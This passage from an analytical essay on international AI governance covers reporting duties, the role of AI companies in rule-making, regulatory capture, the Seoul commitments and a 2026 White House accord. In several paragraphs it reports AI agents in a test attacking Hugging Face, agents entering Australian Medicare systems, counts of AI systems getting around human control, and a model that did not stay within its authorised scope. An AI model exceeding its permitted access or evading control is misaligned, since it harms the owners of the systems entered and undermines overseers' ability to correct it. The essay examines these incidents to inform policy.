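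Public information about such incidents is poor. The Loss of Control Observatory, which Britain's AI Security Institute funds, recorded more than 300 cases in July of AI systems getting around human control, almost twice as many as in June. It had counted more than 1,600 in 2026, according to Dagens PS's *Centralbankschefen varnar* (2026). But the count relies on public posts on the social network X, so it would miss any incident that a company kept to itself. The rise may also partly reflect the attention the Hugging Face attack drew to the subject. A board that received compulsory reports from developers could give governments a much better idea of whether the problem was growing.

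A direct line to the companies would also have been useful because an American developer whose agents turn up in a foreign government's systems has to know whom to call. Ten developers that each kept contacts in 190 countries would have 1,900 relationships to maintain, compared with 200 if everyone went through a central board. In July, Sweden's government made the National Cyber Security Centre the contact point for companies that develop advanced models, according to Dagens PS. The US–China incident channel would not have helped here, since Australia is not part of it.

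Enforcing these functions would still depend mostly on national law. An international board could agree on a reporting form and a deadline, but legislatures would have to require developers to use them. National authorities would also need the power to inspect a company's records and, in a serious case, to stop its tests. The law would have to cover systems that a company uses only internally, a gap Mehta identified in existing rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so a reporting duty that applied only once a product went on sale could easily have failed to cover them.

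### The case against needing a new body

Existing institutions arguably coped. Anthropic held Mythos back before anyone ordered it to. In April, American regulators called the heads of the largest Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations about the risks of falling behind on repairs. The FSB added an international forum without a new treaty or headquarters.

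The response to the Hugging Face attack also looks fairly quick. The victim disclosed it within five days of its start, and METR and Redwood published their findings within seven weeks. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company over the attack. A new international board might have spent those weeks arguing about whether the incident fell within its mandate, given that the FSB took four months to turn a draft of voluntary practices into a final version.

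These examples are more convincing for the United States than for other countries. A meeting between American regulators and American banks did little for a bank in Canada or Brazil. Britain has one of the best-equipped government testing bodies, yet Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident. City AM also reported that her committee thought financial authorities were doing too little about AI's risks, while regulators said their current rules were sufficient.

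Independent evaluators are also in a weaker position than their speed in August suggests. METR and Redwood could hardly have reconstructed the agents' behaviour without OpenAI's records. This works well when a company cooperates, but an evaluator has no obvious remedy when a company refuses. The outcome at Hugging Face may also have been partly luck, if METR is right that the agents were mostly looking for information about their test. Agents with a more destructive aim could have done far more damage in the week before OpenAI began to contain them.

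The Medicare case is the hardest to describe as coping, because the Australian government depended on a foreign company to discover the intrusion and choose to report it. A stability board might have helped, but simpler measures could fix much of the problem. Governments could require developers to monitor their agents and to notify anyone whose systems those agents enter. Australia could impose these requirements on companies that do business there. A US law would cover more of the leading developers and, unlike the voluntary White House accord of September, would be binding. Each government could also publish a contact point, as Sweden did.

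## AI companies as parties to the rules

Bremmer and Suleyman wanted AI companies to attend the summits, help write international agreements and sign them, although a government can make a company obey a law without its signature. Companies have since signed two agreements of roughly this kind, one in Seoul in 2024 and one at the White House in 2026. Neither provides much evidence that a signed agreement can replace a law.

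### What the principle gives companies

*The AI power paradox* proposes an inclusiveness principle under which companies would be "signatories to any agreements on AI". They would not have the same rights as states, which would always keep a final veto over policy, and governments would settle some matters without them. Scientists, ethicists, trade unions and civil society groups would also take part, along with anyone else who has knowledge of AI, power over it or a stake in it.

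Two of Bremmer and Suleyman's three reasons follow from the technopolar argument: companies decide what the models do, and they know things about them that governments do not. The third is that if developers took part from the start, governments would have less need for expensive fights later. In earlier waves of technology, governments left companies alone until they overstepped and then reacted harshly, which served neither the companies nor the public. Bremmer and Suleyman conceded in F&D that bringing companies into high diplomacy might be close to unprecedented.

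They also wrote that governments must guard against regulatory capture by technology companies, but they did not say how. The main safeguard they offered was the states' veto. This is weaker than it sounds, because they argued for including companies on the grounds that governments neither understand nor control AI, and an official who needs a company to explain what a clause would do is badly placed to veto it.

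### Four different roles

People who argue about including AI companies in rule-making often mean different things by it. A company may be *consulted*, commenting on a draft that the rule-makers are free to leave unchanged. It may *give evidence*, such as test results or access to a model, either voluntarily or because it is legally required to. The briefing on Mythos that the FSB requested from Anthropic, for instance, would have given the company no say over the FSB's conclusions. A company may also *sign*, and so accept obligations of its own, or *vote* on what everyone must do.

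| Role | Banks and the FSB | Companies in the Partnership on AI | Companies in the 2023 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Yes, on draft standards | Yes | Yes |
| Giving evidence | Yes, largely through national supervisors who can demand it | Voluntarily | Yes, including access for auditors |
| Signing | No | They join as members but accept no binding rules | Yes |
| Voting | No | Yes, through seats on the board | Unclear, but states can overrule them |

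The financial model that Bremmer and Suleyman borrowed binds companies without making them parties to the rules, which is awkward for their proposal. No bank signs or votes on the FSB's standards, but JPMorgan Chase still has to hold its extra capital because American regulators require it. Banks may have more informal influence than their lack of a formal role suggests, since Skinner found it difficult to learn who sits in the working groups.

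A company's signature matters more where no government is willing or able to pass a law. Most of the world was in that position in 2023, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on advanced AI. But a signature that substitutes for a law constrains the company only to the extent that breaking the agreement has consequences.

Bremmer and Suleyman's example of a good forum was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. Its first board was split equally between companies and outsiders, so companies vote there, but on research and non-binding guidance. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had not found that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes. Baidu, the partnership's first Chinese member, left the same year. The partnership may be a useful place to talk, but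 it offers little evidence that companies will accept binding rules if they help to write them.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which has given private parties a vote since 1919, is a better precedent. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who vote individually. But the employers' delegates represent business in general, and the conventions they help pass bind only the countries that ratify them.

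Suppose 100 countries set up an AI body on the ILO's pattern, with companies in the employers' seats. The companies would have 100 of the 400 votes. The ILO needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a convention, so under the same rule 134 votes could block a proposal if everyone voted. The companies would need support from only 34 of the other 300 delegates.

### The authors' interests

Suleyman was asking for his own company, Inflection AI, to have a place in the negotiations. In March 2024, Microsoft hired him and most of Inflection's staff. The essay disclosed his position at Inflection, but it praised the Partnership on AI without mentioning that he had been one of that group's first two chairs.

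Bremmer's interest is less direct. Eurasia Group sells political advice to businesses and investors, and companies with a role in diplomacy would presumably need more of it. Much of his recent work also rests on the idea that technology companies rival states, which the proposal assumes.

None of this makes the argument wrong. Some of what the authors asked for would have been expensive for Inflection, above all the duty to prove that its systems were safe. But the parts that impose little or no burden on companies, such as giving them a place at the summit, deserve the closest scrutiny.

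### The evidence on capture

Companies do much of their lobbying in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who see it up close. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers, mostly in the United States. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers counted a case as capture only if industry influence had produced a policy that harmed the public interest, which excludes lobbying for good rules and failed lobbying for bad ones.

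Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss and in what terms, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other method of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in nine. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and likened this to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. Some interviewees worried that companies' voluntary commitments were setting the agenda for later regulation.

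These findings are a reason not to invite developers in from the start, because that is when officials decide which problems to work on. A company that joins early can persuade them to leave a subject out, so it never comes to a vote.

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that companies would secure weak rules or none. This points to another problem with the states' veto, which can block a bad agreement but can't rescue a good proposal that companies have talked governments out of or weakened until it is ineffective.

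The study is limited by its small sample of 17 people, some of whom the researchers found through referrals. The interviews record what informed observers believed, not how often companies got what they wanted. The interviewees also suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about when a policy had harmed the public interest.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others had sent to US agencies in 40 consultations on AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. These findings give little support to the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material.

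That is mildly reassuring about consultation but less informative about evidence. A developer's most valuable evidence is its knowledge of its own models, which it does not have to disclose in a public comment. The study also counted only the sources that commenters cited and did not test whether agencies changed their rules in response.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) give a more alarming account in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They found 249 instances of what they classed as capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and they think governments and the public should treat the problem as an emergency. But their count depends on what journalists choose to cover, and they do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. Their most relevant example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which industry helped to draft. They say each stage of drafting weakened the code, until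 protections for human rights became optional.

Capture can happen without bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who know they lack expertise and turn to the experts, who work for the dominant companies and have their own interests. This is a reason to keep the four roles apart. A company that volunteers test results while helping to write the rule can choose both the facts officials see and the conclusion. It has less freedom to choose the facts if the law makes it hand over specified results. Wei and colleagues recommended that governments and civil society groups build their own technical expertise, with funding from outside the industry.

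### Legitimacy, incumbents and sovereignty

The One World Trust is the only critic here that directly addressed the 2023 essay's inclusiveness principle. It warned that the principle could give companies undue influence. The others object to corporate power over AI in general, or to Bremmer's later work.

One objection is that companies have no right to a place in international rule-making. Bremmer and Suleyman accepted that companies may lack the legitimacy that comes from democracy or a social contract, but thought governance would fail without them. *Silicon Sovereigns*, a 2026 review essay by Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, cites a UN study of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. The study found that the seven G7 countries belonged to all of them and more than a hundred other countries belonged to none. Including companies could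 therefore give a few American firms a seat before half the world's governments have one.

Gabriela Ramos, a former OECD chief of staff who oversaw UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, argues that companies should not write the rules at all. *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* (Ramos, 2026) discusses a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department. Anthropic insisted on safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign entities, and Anthropic sued. Ramos argues that governments have failed if a private company has to insist on basic limits.

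Bremmer and Suleyman could draw the opposite lesson, that a company that is party to the rules may defend a limit that a government wants to drop. Relying on this would be risky, since nobody elected Anthropic and a less scrupulous competitor could offer to do the work instead.

Another objection is that the companies with seats would write rules that suit themselves and keep newcomers out. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought large companies might want the law to require whatever they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. But only three of the 17 interviews covered the use of policy against competitors. One expert said developers were not yet trying to create barriers to competitors because they had not turned AI into a successful business. That reason is weaker now, given how much the leading developers earn.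 Another expert thought the price of a billion-dollar training run was a far bigger barrier than any regulation.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also doubts that the industry wants regulation as a shield, and writes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for it in recent decades. He worries at least as much that other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and media companies, could lobby a central regulator to slow a technology that threatens their incomes. A body with seats for every interested party would have to deal with these groups too.

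The last objection is that companies are less like states than the essay suggests. The defence department's treatment of Anthropic does not look like a negotiation between states. Chesterman agrees with Bremmer that AI is moving economic and political power away from governments, but he gives examples of governments taking it back. China's campaign against its technology companies from 2020 to 2023 reduced their value by trillions of dollars, and Alibaba split into six units. In 1858 Britain took over the territories and armies of the East India Company, which Bremmer has cited as an early corporate power.

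If governments can do this when they choose, Bremmer and Suleyman were wrong to claim that an agreement without companies is doomed. Governments lack the will, and Chesterman doesn't expect them to find it soon, because they fear holding back innovation or falling behind their rivals. He also points out that organisations like the UN are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies, and often strongly opposed to it. His suggestions include better-organised users and breaking up companies that are too big to regulate, neither of which involves giving companies a seat.

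### Bremmer's revision

In May 2025 *Foreign Affairs* published Bremmer's essay *The Technopolar Paradox*, subtitled "The Frightening Fusion of Tech Power and State Power". In his summary for GZERO Media, Bremmer recalls three futures he had sketched in 2021. Companies might displace governments as the main powers in a global digital order, governments might regain control of a divided internet, or the state might give way to a new order led by technology firms.

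Events did not neatly follow any of the three. Governments pushed back with export bans and industrial policy, which hurt companies that had relied on open markets, such as Apple and Tesla, and helped those with close ties to Washington, such as Microsoft and Palantir. But the companies also gained influence inside the US government. Bremmer pointed to Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help Trump win in 2024 and then received sweeping authority over the federal government while still running his own companies.

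This undermines the 2023 proposal more than its critics do. Bremmer and Suleyman treated states and companies as separate parties and relied on the states to protect the public from the companies. If the heads of a few companies shape what the American government wants, they also have some influence over how it uses its veto. Bremmer thought Chinese companies serve the goals of the Communist Party. If so, their signatures would add little to the government's. His summary did not discuss what this meant for having companies as signatories.

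Bremmer may have overstated the fusion. Two weeks later, the columnist Adrian Wooldridge disputed it in *Tech bros are facing the end of the 'technipolar moment'* (2025), which described the industry's political influence as weak despite its support for Trump. Chesterman notes that Musk's time in an office next to the White House was brief. But a company can shape one decision about AI without a permanent place in government, and a president who dislikes regulation may be easy to persuade.

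### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Inflection, which Suleyman had left two months earlier. The others came from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later, two of them Chinese.

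Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models, define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and explain how it planned to keep its models below that level. It would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that level. The companies were to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

This was partly what Bremmer and Suleyman had asked for. The signatories were international and included a Chinese developer at a time when the US and Chinese governments had only just begun to talk about AI. But the companies and the governments signed separate documents, so neither group had obligations to the other. Scientists, unions and civil society groups signed neither document.

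The commitments also left the companies to check their own compliance. The companies promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing their models, so a company could keep that promise by saying that none did.

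Publication is the easiest part of the companies' record to judge. In March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Mistral, Zhipu AI and Inflection were among the eight missing. xAI's first version was only a draft. Sixty percent is poor for a promise that only required companies to write and publish a document, though it is probably better than governments would have achieved with a treaty in nine months.

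It is harder to tell whether companies followed their frameworks. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its AI safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing full safety information at the time, according to Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

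The promise to hold back a dangerous model has had mixed results. Anthropic restricted Mythos. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Both companies might have done the same without signing any commitment.

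Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Seoul text contains no exception for companies without such a lead. But it lets each company write its own thresholds and procedures, so a company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient.

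The summits also changed. Companies were taking part by then, but governments were using the meetings to court them. Chesterman thought that the Paris summit, where the frameworks were due, at times looked more like a trade fair than a meeting to restrain companies. Ramos noticed that press coverage of Paris focused on the investments France had attracted, and that the defining image of the 2026 summit in India showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi surrounded by technology executives.

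### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, where Suleyman works, was not among them. The accord is closer to the 2023 proposal than Seoul was because a head of state and company leaders signed the same document, but no other government signed it.

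The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. American companies are already used to this arrangement in accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. The act tightened the rules on internal controls, auditors and board committees, created a body to inspect the auditors, and made executives liable to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts.

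The accord, by contrast, is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's report on the signing. He also said he would name someone to oversee it. Five days later he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*. An official who answers to the president could put real pressure on a company, but could also ignore a breach if the president wanted him to.

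An outside auditor would still improve on Seoul, where companies could exclude outsiders entirely. Its value depends on who chooses the auditor, how much of the company's work the auditor can see, and whether anyone else reads the findings. An auditor who reports only to the board might find a serious problem that the public, and the governments of countries like Australia, never hear about. The accord is too new to judge how well the companies have kept it.

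### Signatures with consequences

The Seoul commitments and the White House accord do not cover companies that stay out of them. The EU's code of practice, though criticised for how it was drafted, deals with this weakness because the AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the act.

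Ball would use a reward instead. He proposes that governments license several private bodies to set standards for AI developers and check that they follow them. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. They would lose that protection if they lost the certificate, so they would have something to lose by leaving, as Bremmer and Suleyman had wanted.

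This would work best on companies that have a lot to lose in court. It would appeal much less to a foreign developer that gives its models away and has no American assets to sue for. Competing private bodies might also win business by being lenient. Ball's safeguards against this include having the government supervise the bodies it licenses. The government would need enough expertise to recognise a lenient standard, and much of that expertise is in the companies.
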